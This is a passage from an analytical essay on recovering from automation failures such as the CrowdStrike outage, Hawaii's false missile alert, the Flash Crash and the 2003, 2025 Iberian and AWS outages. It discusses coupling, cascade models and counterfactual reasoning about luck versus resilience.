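Both figures make the repair look faster than it was, though, because they are measured against all the Windows computers that ran the software before the update, including any that never crashed. If half of those computers had crashed, 97 percent online overall would mean that 6 percent of the crashed computers, about half a million, were still down after five days.

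### What restarting did not undo

An organization may still have a lot of recovering to do after its computers are running again. Staff at Mass General Brigham kept notes on paper during the outage and had to update the electronic records afterwards. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, which left crews and aircraft in the wrong cities, and passengers lost days that a refund could not restore. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes the shutdown caused, so Delta kept cancelling flights after other carriers had largely recovered.

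Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, cites estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion in losses for the Fortune 500 and close to $2 billion for health care. These figures are rough, but CrowdStrike's customers clearly bore most of the loss, whereas Knight Capital bore most of the loss from its own mistake. Delta sued CrowdStrike to recover its losses, but customers seeking compensation from a supplier have to overcome the liability limits in their contracts, and passengers and patients had no contract with CrowdStrike.

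Hospitals faced the most serious potential harm. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported only "varying effects" across the country. A year later, Tully and colleagues published what they believe are the first measurements of those effects.

Their team, at the University of California, San Diego, was already monitoring US hospitals for signs of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's data until it pays. Every three hours, the researchers sent signals to the computers at each hospital's internet addresses and recorded which ones responded. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of responses differed by at least two standard deviations from its level over the preceding two weeks, which is well outside the usual variation. Every two and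 a half hours, they also tested the connections that outside programs use to request patient records from software made by Epic, a large supplier. They compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side.

Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34 percent) showed a disruption right after the update. Scans of the record connections found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before.

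The researchers then looked into what each of the 1,098 disrupted services did, for example by visiting its web page. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients. These included systems for viewing scans, devices for monitoring fetuses and hearts, and the portals staff use to read patients' records. Another 169 were services that a hospital needs to function, such as staff schedules and networked printers. More than half, 631, were either unrelated to care or impossible to identify.

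About 58 percent of the disruptions detected in the address scans ended within 6 hours, while 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. For the organizations whose record connections failed, the median was 5.1 hours. Recovery takes much longer after a successful cyberattack, when hospitals work without their normal systems for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage. The disruptions were presumably shorter partly because nobody was trying to prevent the repair. The supplier said what was wrong on the same day, and the hospitals' data was still there when the computers started.

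The study measured whether hospital computers responded to outside scans, not what happened to patients. Staff at one hospital may have worked around an unresponsive server, while another hospital may have lost bedside computers that no outside scan could detect. The method also misses many services in the cloud or behind firewalls, and the data came largely from hospitals that use Epic. The scans could not identify which hospitals ran CrowdStrike's software, so some of the 759 may be due to a separate failure in Microsoft's cloud service that began in the central United States on the evening of 18 July. The jump from 6 failures a day to 128 is far too large to be ordinary variation, but 759 is best treated as a rough estimate.

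Nobody has good figures on how many patients the CrowdStrike outage harmed, or how badly. Research on cyberattacks gives some idea of how such harm could occur. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer check which instruments were sterile. A hospital can reschedule an operation, but a patient whose condition gets worse in the meantime may not fully recover. The lack of reported deaths from the outage is weak evidence that the harm to patients was small, since no one was in a position to count any deaths.

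### How Hawaii sent and cancelled its alert

Hawaii's false alert began with human error. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor misunderstood who the drill was for and was not in the room to oversee it.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of the FCC's early findings, describes how the false alert was sent. The night supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill." Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise, but the officer at the alert terminal later said he had not heard the word "exercise" and had believed the threat was real. He chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the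 one for a test, and he clicked yes.

No one else had to approve the officer's message, although any of his colleagues could have told him it was a drill. The television station ABC7 reported that he had a history of confusing drills with real events.

After that click, almost every step was automatic. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* explains that a federal system called IPAWS takes a single message from a state agency and passes it on to television, radio and mobile phones. Most broadcasters' equipment relayed the message within seconds. McGinnis told the Senate committee that some stations did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, and that the equipment would do so in future. The change should help in a real attack, but it would also spread a false alarm a little further.

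The machines worked as designed, so the episode is poor evidence about whether automated systems can contain their own errors. It is more useful for understanding what happens when people have to correct a mistake that machines spread in seconds. Wiley's timeline shows how the 38 minutes passed.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the staff realize that the public has received it |
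| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:13 to 8:26 | Staff contact county agencies and broadcasters |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction over the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in and writes the correction |
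| 8:45 | The agency sends it |

The cancellation at 8:12 instructed broadcasters' and phone companies' equipment to stop repeating the alert, which protected people whose phones had been off or out of range until then. It did not delete the alert from phones that had already received it or send their owners an all-clear. Similarly, withdrawing the CrowdStrike file kept it from reaching more computers but did not by itself repair those that had already crashed.

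### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency could have sent a correction through the same software that had sent the alert, but it was slow to do so because it had never planned for a false alert. Its checklist for missile alerts had no step for correcting a false one, and it had no prepared text for a correction. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, a review for Hawaii's governor, considers this lack of preparation the main cause of the delay. He adds that the checklist did not tell staff to notify the agency's own public information officer.

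The delay had two main parts. The governor knew at 8:09 that the alert was false, but the agency's staff did not meet to discuss a correction over the alert systems until 8:27. They then needed an event code, which identifies the type of message for the equipment. Hara writes that staff had to create one, but in Wiley's more detailed account they chose an existing code, Civil Emergency Message, and called FEMA to check that it was suitable.

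The state at first said it had sent the correction after getting authorization from FEMA, according to Civil Beat's *Tick Tock of Terror* (2018). Federal approval added little delay once the staff got through to FEMA on their second attempt, because everyone agreed on the code within 45 seconds. The state agency then took another 14 minutes to write and send a message that began, "There is no missile threat or danger to the State of Hawaii."

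Officials disagreed about how much the overloaded phone lines mattered. Senator Brian Schatz, who chaired the hearing at which McGinnis testified, thought the 38-minute delay would have been much shorter if officials had been able to reach one another. Hara's review also found that key officials could not communicate because the mobile networks were full.

NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC's investigators were less convinced. They found that congestion had not stopped the agency from contacting FEMA or the state and local authorities. The agency's employees also had access to a service that prioritizes emergency workers' calls, but none reported using it. The investigators are more convincing about the correction itself, since the agency needed only one short call to FEMA and its own terminal to send it. Jammed lines probably did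 more to slow the spread of the news by word of mouth.

Meanwhile the agency relied on broadcasters and social media. It posted a correction on Twitter at 8:20, but the governor did not repeat it until 8:24 because he did not know his password. The alert had set off a loud tone on phones across the state, while the Twitter correction reached only people who happened to look there. Someone sheltering in a bathroom with no internet connection might well have received the alert and missed the correction. For this reason, the FCC's staff recommended that agencies correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it, and also use social media.

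By the time the official correction arrived at 8:45, many people may have worked out for themselves that the alert was false. A missile takes about 20 minutes to fly from North Korea to Hawaii, so one that had set off a warning at 8:07 would have landed well before then.

### The fear and distrust that remained

UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that many people stayed anxious for days after they knew there was no missile. Nickolas Jones and a fellow psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, studied 1.2 million Twitter messages from almost 15,000 users who probably lived in Hawaii. According to ScienceAlert, they began with messages from six weeks before the alert so they could compare users' language afterwards with how the same users normally wrote.

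The comparison with earlier messages makes this more convincing than a survey taken afterwards, which would rely on people remembering how they had felt. Still, words are an imperfect measure of anxiety, because a person who tweets about fear two days later may just be discussing the news. Twitter users are also not typical of the population, and the study could not include people who were too upset to write anything.

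The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, studied a shorter period, collecting more than 14,000 messages from the morning of the alert, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). These messages can show how people responded at the time, but not how long their distress lasted.

According to Hara, the false alert also "severely degraded" the public's trust in the agency and in the warning systems. That could do much more harm than the fright that morning. If even a few people ignore the next real warning because they remember this one, the false alert could contribute to deaths. Nobody can measure this effect until another warning comes. A faster correction would probably have reduced the loss of trust, since much of the public anger was about the delay, but people would still have remembered the mistake.

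### Whether the corrections would have worked on another day

CrowdStrike stopped the spread by withdrawing the faulty file. This counts as resilience because the company could already withdraw files before the outage, and doing so would have worked just as well with twice as many customers. But the company had no arrangement for halting a release when the first computers failed, and the withdrawal, which took 78 minutes, could easily have taken longer. The number of computers that crashed also depended on how many were online at that hour.

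The repair depended on safe mode, which Windows has had for decades to deal with this kind of faulty software, and on technicians who knew how to use it. Both would have been available if the failure had happened in a different week, so the ability to repair the computers was also resilience. The speed of the repair is harder to rely on. Twice as many crashed computers would have meant about twice as much work for the same technicians, and organizations could not easily borrow help from neighbors with the same problem. Computers in unstaffed offices or at remote sites would have taken longer to repair.

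Most of the changes CrowdStrike announced would limit how many computers a bad file reaches. The company now sends each new file to a small group first, watches for trouble and then moves on to larger groups. Customers can also choose when to receive the files. If the first group is 1 percent of all computers and the company notices the crashes in time, the other 99 percent never receive the faulty file. But customers in later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

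None of the changes described in CrowdStrike's August 2024 analysis gave a crashed computer a way to download a fix. In 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, a feature that lets a Windows 11 computer that cannot start normally go online from a separate recovery system and look for a repair. If customers had had this feature in July 2024, many of the corrections could have arrived over the internet.

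In Hawaii, the agency already had the power to cancel the alert, but its staff had to improvise the correction. The recovery still shows some resilience, because state law required the agency to have people on duty at all times, and they had the software and authority to send a second message. A correction would therefore have gone out on almost any day. The size of the audience would have made no difference, since one message could reach everyone.

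The timing of the correction depended much more on luck. People might have received it before 8:30 if someone had proposed the Civil Emergency Message at 8:10 instead of 8:27, and they might have waited an hour if FEMA had not answered the second call. Hawaii's emergency management agency has since prepared a template for correcting false alerts and now requires two people to approve each alert. The FCC concluded that neither the false alert nor the long delay would have happened if Hawaii had adopted reasonable safeguards earlier.

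It is hard to say whether another state would have done better. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner, told the Senate hearing about other false alerts within the past year in Polk County, Iowa, and Riverside County, California. A member of Congress asked her how long it had taken to retract them. She did not have the figures with her, and the FCC had no system for reporting false alerts at the time.

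## How coupling and reversibility limit the damage from one error

The damage from an error depends on how far it spreads and how much of the harm people can undo. In the four failures, errors spread very quickly, but people had several ways to recover. Power grids and cloud computing have had worse chain failures, in which safeguards failed or added to the damage.

### What makes a system tightly coupled

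In 1979, four small failures combined to melt much of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who retells the accident in *Accidents, Normal*, built a theory on it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

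Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the next, leaving little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a part that fails. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

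Most accidents are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Knight, Hawaii's emergency agency and CrowdStrike each left out an ordinary precaution, such as a check by a second person or a trial on a few computers. Perrow calls accidents caused by such lapses component failure accidents and considers them preventable. The Flash Crash is closer to a normal accident, because traders and their programs mostly did what they were supposed to do.

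Perrow lists six signs of tight coupling. He did not rate the four failures on them, but a plausible rating looks like this.

| Sign of tight coupling | Flash Crash | Knight | Hawaii | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work cannot wait | Tight: trades took a fraction of a second | Tight: orders left at once | Tight: phones sounded within about a minute | Loose: most computers could have waited for the file |
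| Steps have a fixed order | Loose: firms could check prices, hedge or leave in any order | Tight: the router followed its code | Tight: one chain ran from agency to phones | Tight: the software loaded before the network |
| Only one method works | Loose: shares traded on several exchanges | Loose: customers could use other brokers | Loose: officials could also use broadcasters and social media | Tight: most crashed computers needed repair by hand |
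| Little slack | Tight: few offers to buy remained | Mixed: capital barely covered the loss | Loose: staff were on duty with a working terminal | Tight: technicians were scarce |
| Only planned buffers help | Mixed: a planned pause, unplanned bargain hunters | Mixed: planned capital, an accidental balance of trades | Loose: some stations had not automated their relays | Loose: computers that were off escaped |
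| Only planned substitutes help | Loose: any investor could replace a missing buyer | Loose: outside investors replaced lost capital | Loose: Twitter carried a correction | Loose: hospital staff could switch to paper |

Most of the tight ratings are in the upper rows, on speed and sequence, and most of the loose ones are in the lower rows, on alternatives. The errors spread fast and far, so loose coupling did not keep them small. It mattered more afterwards, when people needed another way to buy, communicate or keep records.

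The last two rows also complicate the distinction between resilience and luck. Perrow writes that buffers and substitutes in loosely coupled systems are "fortuitously available", but finding one isn't luck when there are so many that people nearly always do, even if nobody could have predicted which. Hawaii had no plan to use Twitter to correct a missile alert, but with broadcasters, county officials and millions of telephone calls available, the news would have got out somehow. Knight was luckier that its purchases and sales nearly balanced, because no other accident would have helped if they hadn't.

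### Whether financial markets are tightly coupled

Perrow includes banking and financial systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the academic James Owen Weatherall give three reasons to agree. Trading firms use models with similar inputs and assumptions, so they tend to act together. Many also use the same kinds of safety checks, so they stop together. Problems also develop faster than people can respond.

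The events of 6 May 2010 support the view that financial markets are tightly coupled. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares within minutes, and market makers' separate safety pauses removed many buyers at once. If we call the market loosely coupled because it recovered quickly, we can't then use loose coupling to explain the recovery, because the argument would be circular.

The market's coupling changed during the afternoon. CME's five-second pause kept futures sellers from selling into the falling price. *The Global Financial Markets*, Cliff and Northrop's review for the British government, describes how some stock exchanges also loosened their connections by invoking a "self-help" rule that let them ignore prices from other exchanges whose data looked wrong. This stops bad prices from spreading, but it also makes it harder for a buyer on one exchange to meet a seller on another,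 so separating parts of a market helps only if each part still has buyers.

Clearfield and Weatherall compare the market to a sandpile. Most grains stay where they land, but once the pile is steep enough, an ordinary grain can start an avalanche. On this view, the market was ready to fall, so it hardly matters whether the trigger was the mutual fund company's sale or, as US authorities later alleged, a London trader's deceptive orders. The comparison explains how an ordinary sale could have such a large effect. It doesn't explain the rebound, since fallen sand doesn't return to the top of the pile, and it doesn't show how to recognize the dangerous state beforehand.

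Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his pessimism. Perrow feared that trying to make such systems safer would add complexity and so cause new accidents. They agree that this happens with backups and added safety devices. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

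But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, they argue, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This sacrifices some efficiency, since closer aircraft would let an airport handle more flights. CrowdStrike made the same kind of trade-off when it began releasing files in stages.

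### Why reversibility is a separate question

Coupling affects how far an error spreads, while reversibility affects how much of the harm people can undo. How far an error spreads does not determine whether it can be undone. If an accountant mistypes an exchange rate that 10,000 spreadsheet cells depend on, all 10,000 are wrong within a second, but correcting the rate fixes them all. If a surgeon removes a patient's healthy kidney, the mistake spreads to nobody else, but no one can reverse it.

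The spreadsheet error is fully reversible only until someone uses the figures. If the accountant's firm pays a supplier too much, it has to ask for the money back, and if it dismisses an employee because the spreadsheet wrongly showed a loss, an apology may not be enough. When an error spreads fast, its harm is harder to reverse because the error has more chances to affect something that people cannot restore.

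All four failures spread quickly and caused both reversible and irreversible harm. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges could cancel share trades, but Cliff and Northrop report that the crash also caused wild swings in some currencies, and currency markets had no provision for cancelling trades afterwards. An investor with linked trades in both markets could therefore have had the share trade cancelled but been stuck with the currency trade.

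Reversibility gives some support to both explanations, resilience and luck. The rules for cancelling trades and the safe mode on Windows computers existed before the errors, so the repairs they allowed were not luck. But nobody had arranged for the errors to cause mostly repairable damage. The system that sent a false missile warning could instead have told people to evacuate by a dangerous road, and a correction would not have helped anyone who had already crashed.

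### A simple model of chain failures

Tight coupling is hard to measure, but a branching model, a standard tool for studying epidemics, makes the idea more exact. Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. The first failure then causes R others, those cause R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

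One error leads to an average of 2 failures in total when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. The same increase in R adds many more failures when R is already high. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures to the average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

Individual errors vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption when many independent things each have a small chance of going wrong. At R = 0.9, about 41 percent of errors then cause no further failure. The average is still 10 because a few errors cause very long chains. A system close to R = 1 can therefore look safe for a long time.

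If R is above 1, a cascade can grow without limit, but it may still die out early by chance. Let q be the probability that it does. If the first failure causes three others, for example, all three of their chains have to die out, which has probability q³. Averaging over the possible numbers of further failures gives an equation for q:

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

The solution is about 0.82 when R is 1.1 and 0.42 when R is 1.5, so four cascades would all die out by chance with probability 0.46 at R = 1.1 and 0.03 at R = 1.5. If we knew only that four errors had died out, we could not rule out that failures tend to multiply slowly, but we would have some reason to doubt that they multiply fast.

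But these probabilities apply to cascades that start with a single failure, and a cascade that has already grown rarely dies out by chance. If ten failures are active at once, all ten chains have to die out. At R = 1.1, the probability is about 14 percent, and with 50 active failures it is below 1 in 10,000. By 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, falling prices had already reached hundreds of shares, so something must have pushed R below 1 to stop the cascade.

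An intervention, such as CME's pause, may stop a cascade, or the cascade may use up what keeps it going. A stop order can sell only once, so a market eventually runs out of stop orders to trigger, although the price may be very low by then. A cascade also ends when there is nobody left to affect, and neither this nor running out of stop orders is evidence that the system's safeguards worked.

Fan-out failures such as the CrowdStrike outage and Hawaii's alert hardly test R, because they stop spreading when the source stops sending, whatever R is. The CrowdStrike outage gives a little evidence about organizations, since an airline without computers could in principle have disabled its airports and suppliers too. Knight's orders moved many share prices but did not bring down other brokers. Of the four failures, only the Flash Crash gives much evidence about whether a growing cascade will stop.

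### Networks that absorb most shocks

Which part of a network fails matters a great deal, but the branching model treats every failure alike. In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts studied networks in which each member fails once a certain share of its neighbors have failed. If that share is 18 percent, one failed neighbor is enough to bring down a member with five neighbors (20 percent) but not a member with six (about 17 percent).

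Extra links give a failure more routes to spread, but they also make each member of the network less dependent on any one neighbor. In a network with many links, most failures die out immediately because the neighbors can withstand them. Occasionally a failure starts among enough vulnerable members to grow, and then the extra links carry it almost everywhere.

In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia (2010) found the same pattern in a simulation of banks. Each bank had lent 20 percent of its assets to other banks, divided equally, and had capital worth 4 percent of its assets. If a bank had four borrowers and one failed, it would lose 5 percent of its assets and fail too. With ten borrowers, it would lose 2 percent and survive, but it would fail if three of them did. When the banks averaged about eight links each, the failure of one bank spread widely in no more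 than five of 1,000 trials. In each of those trials, every bank failed.

Networks can also depend on each other, as when a power grid needs computers to control it and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this by pairing each member of one network with a member of another, so that neither could work without its partner. If members have four links on average, a single random network holds together until about 75 percent of them have failed at random. Two paired networks collapse abruptly after about 39 percent of the members of one have failed.

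None of these models describes a real market or grid. Real networks are not random, and the simulated banks had no managers who could raise money or call a regulator. But the models show that a system can absorb hundreds of shocks and can still fail completely from another of the same size.

In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, Crutchfield (2009) makes the broader claim that such fragility is a natural and inevitable result of building sophisticated systems. One of his examples is portfolio insurance, automated selling that investors used to limit their losses, which has been partly blamed for the worldwide stock market crash of October 1987. The example is good, but calling fragility inevitable is too strong. Air traffic control became safer as it grew more sophisticated, because its designers used some of that sophistication to keep aircraft apart.

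### The North American blackout of 2003

Large power grids are among the most tightly coupled systems people have built, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines at once and may overload them.

On 14 August 2003, a cascading power failure blacked out parts of the northeastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy failed shortly after 2:14 p.m., so its operators did not realize that their grid was in trouble. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall. Other lines took up the load, and at 4:05 p.m. the loss of one more line started an uncontrollable cascade. It ended within about seven minutes and left some 50 million people without power.

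For the first hour, the coupling was loose enough that people could have stopped the failure. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. could have prevented the blackout, but after that there was no time to act. The cascade ended partly because the power surges weakened with distance and partly because protective devices had cut the grid into separate islands, some of which had enough generation to keep running.

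Restoring power took up to four days in parts of the United States, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone. The estimate is based on how many people would normally have died on those days, so it includes deaths that no doctor linked to the power failure.

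### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power less than 90 seconds after the first power plants disconnected. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), the blackout affected about 55 million people and was the first major one caused by voltage that was too high. Voltage on a grid tends to rise when its lines carry little power and fall when they carry a lot.

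Half an hour earlier, power and voltage on the Spanish grid had begun to swing. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed the swings by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage. These measures also raised the voltage.

At 12:32 p.m., solar and wind plants began to reduce their output or disconnect. The main steps are in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants producing 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later Spain lost another 727 megawatts, and a second after that another 928. Many of the plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, and the lines carried less power without them, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. R was not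 fixed here, because each failure made the next one more likely.

Some plants had also set their protective devices to disconnect at voltages the rules required them to tolerate. Bialek notes that the voltage on Spain's transmission grid was below its legal maximum until 12:33:18. Each device protected its own plant, but together they removed much of the generation the grid needed, similar to how the market makers' safety pauses had removed the buyers in 2010.

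The grid had slack, but operators didn't have enough time to use it. About 42 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was disconnected at 12:32. Reconnecting it would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to do this by hand. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

The last defense was automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when a grid has too little generation. It was already in place and it activated, but disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines even further, which raised the voltage more. The investigation found that the grid would have collapsed even without it, so load shedding did not cause the blackout. Still, a protection that works against one kind of failure can do harm in another. Load shedding made the overvoltage worse here, but operators in Ohio should have used it in 2003.

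At 12:33:21, protective devices cut the power lines between Spain and France. This spared the rest of the European grid any significant disturbance. In Spain and Portugal, the cascade stopped because there was nothing left to disconnect. One could therefore describe the event as a resilient recovery by Europe's grid or as a total failure of Spain's and Portugal's.

Operators then had to restart the grid. Most power plants need outside electricity to start, so grids keep a few "black-start" plants that can start on their own. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that two such plants in Portugal failed to start at first and succeeded only at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. A line from Spain came back at 6:36 p.m. and sped up the work. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's at about 4 a.m. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), 99.95 percent of Spanish demand was being met again by 7 a.m.

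These times explain why accounts disagree about the blackout's length. Bialek gives 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain, roughly when the transmission grids were fully restored, while UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives about 17 hours, until the last customers had power. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including three members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator. That is a count of known cases, so it isn't comparable with the statistical estimate for New York.

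### The Amazon outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

Other programs find DynamoDB, a database service run by AWS, by looking up its address in a directory. Three copies of an automatic program kept the directory up to date, so that the work could continue if one failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies interfered with each other and caused a small error. One was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the directory entry was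 empty, and the automatic programs could not repair it. This is the sort of accident Perrow expected from backups, since a single copy could not have interfered with itself in this way.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But the outage continued until 2:20 p.m., nearly twelve hours after they corrected the original error.

The delay came from services that depended on the database, DynamoDB. One of them manages the physical servers that run customers' programs, and it needed DynamoDB to check in with every server every few minutes. During the outage these checks failed, and the servers gradually dropped off its list of available machines. When the database came back, the service tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that its attempts expired before they finished, and the retries added to the queue.

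AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several remedies, its engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the managing computers, and by 5:28 a.m. all the servers were back on the list. A backlog of network settings then built up, so newly started machines could not communicate properly. Automatic health checks wrongly flagged some of them as broken and removed working capacity from service. This safeguard made the problem worse until engineers switched part of it off at 9:36 a.m.

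The outage also disrupted some of the systems needed for recovery. Engineers had to repair important internal tools before they could make further progress, and customers could not open support requests until 2:40 a.m. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the system to keep working if the check did not respond, but had not designed it to handle an incorrect response.

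Other parts of AWS were more loosely coupled. Programs already running on its servers kept running, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those. Much of the harm was also reversible, because AWS had stored many delayed messages and processed them later. But customers' call centers lost calls that could not be recovered. AWS's account covers only its own services, not losses or injuries among the people who relied on its customers.

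### Recovering with help from outside

The damage from all three chain failures was limited, as in the four earlier cases. The most important difference is how much the failure left unaffected. Spain could draw power from France within about an hour of the collapse because the French grid had disconnected in time. Portugal, whose only land connection is with Spain, depended longer on its own black-start plants. AWS's engineers first had to repair some of their own tools.

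The four earlier failures left more resources untouched than the AWS failure did. Investors still had money, technicians could still repair computers, and Hawaii's alert system could still send a correction. The organizations whose recovery keys were on a crashed server in July 2024 had the problem most similar to AWS's.

This weakens the resilience reading's inference that other systems would recover as these four did. Spare capacity, skilled staff and a way to disconnect the source help another system only if they keep working during the failure, and none of the four cases tested that as severely as the Iberian blackout or the AWS outage did. Organizations can check some of this in advance, for example by testing whether their engineers can still log in when the main database is down.

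## Whether the timing was favorable

Some of the errors came at convenient moments, as the luck reading claims. The Flash Crash happened early enough for prices to have more than an hour to recover before the stock market closed, and CrowdStrike's faulty update went out before most offices in Europe and America had opened. But some of the timing was bad. Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, Knight's failure began at the busy opening of trading, and Hawaii's alert came during a crisis with North Korea.

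### How to test a different past

Insurers study such questions using counterfactual risk analysis. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's, co-written by Gordon Woo, a catastrophe researcher at the modeling company RMS, explains the method. The analyst changes one condition of a past event and works out what would have followed. A change that makes the outcome worse is called a downward counterfactual, and one that makes it better is called an upward counterfactual.

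In February 2013, for example, a blizzard raised the sea at Boston by four feet at low tide. At high tide, the same surge would have caused a flood expected once in a hundred years. Boston was lucky, but Lloyd's puts the chance of the surge coinciding with high tide at about 1 in 6, so most other arrival times would also have avoided that flood.

Lloyd's focuses mainly on downward counterfactuals, because insurers need to know how large their losses could become. This focus is too one-sided for judging luck, because it makes almost every event look lucky.

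Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Experts who put more effort into exploring alternative pasts were more likely to assign too much probability to too many of them. Experts with strong theories tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. The first mistake is a risk for people who attribute recovered automation failures to luck, and the second is a risk for those who attribute them to resilience.

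It helps to look for changes that would have made the outcome better as well as worse, and to estimate how likely each one was. It also helps to check that the condition could have changed without others changing too. Lloyd's suggests that the global ransomware attack of May 2017 would have done far more damage before March, when Microsoft released a patch. But the attackers used code that became public only in April, so an earlier attack would also have required the code to leak earlier.

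A simulation meant to change one condition can unintentionally change another. In 2009 a pilot landed a passenger jet on the Hudson River after geese disabled its engines, and everyone survived. Investigators later used flight simulators to test whether he could have returned to LaGuardia airport. All four attempts to reach the nearest runway succeeded, but they required an almost immediate turn, and a run with a 35-second delay ended in a crash. A real crew needs some of those seconds to understand what has happened, so the successful runs changed the pilot's knowledge in addition to the plane's route.

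### If the Flash Crash had come just before the close

Cliff and Northrop argue that only "mere lucky timing" prevented a much larger disaster on 6 May 2010. Their argument has four steps:

1. The crash could have happened at any time that day.
2. If it had happened just before the close, New York would have ended the day with its biggest fall ever and had no time to rebound.
3. Traders in Tokyo, who were already worried about Greece and had no other explanation for the fall, would have sold.
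4. European markets would have followed, and 7 May could have become the date of a global collapse that dwarfed any earlier crash.

The official investigation did not name the time of day as a cause of the crash, but the time affected how many buyers there were. Offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk by more than half between the early morning and 2:30 p.m., so a crash was less likely in the morning.

The dangerous period was also short. Cliff and Northrop imagine the crash happening "a couple of hours or so later", but the stock market closed at 4 p.m., only 75 minutes after the E-Mini's low. They also place the fall in the last 15 minutes of trading. A crash that was equally likely at any point in the six-and-a-half-hour trading day had about a 4 percent chance of happening in those 15 minutes, or about 12 percent if it could happen only in the last two hours. The dangerous period may have been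 even shorter, because the E-Mini took only three minutes to make up most of its sudden fall.

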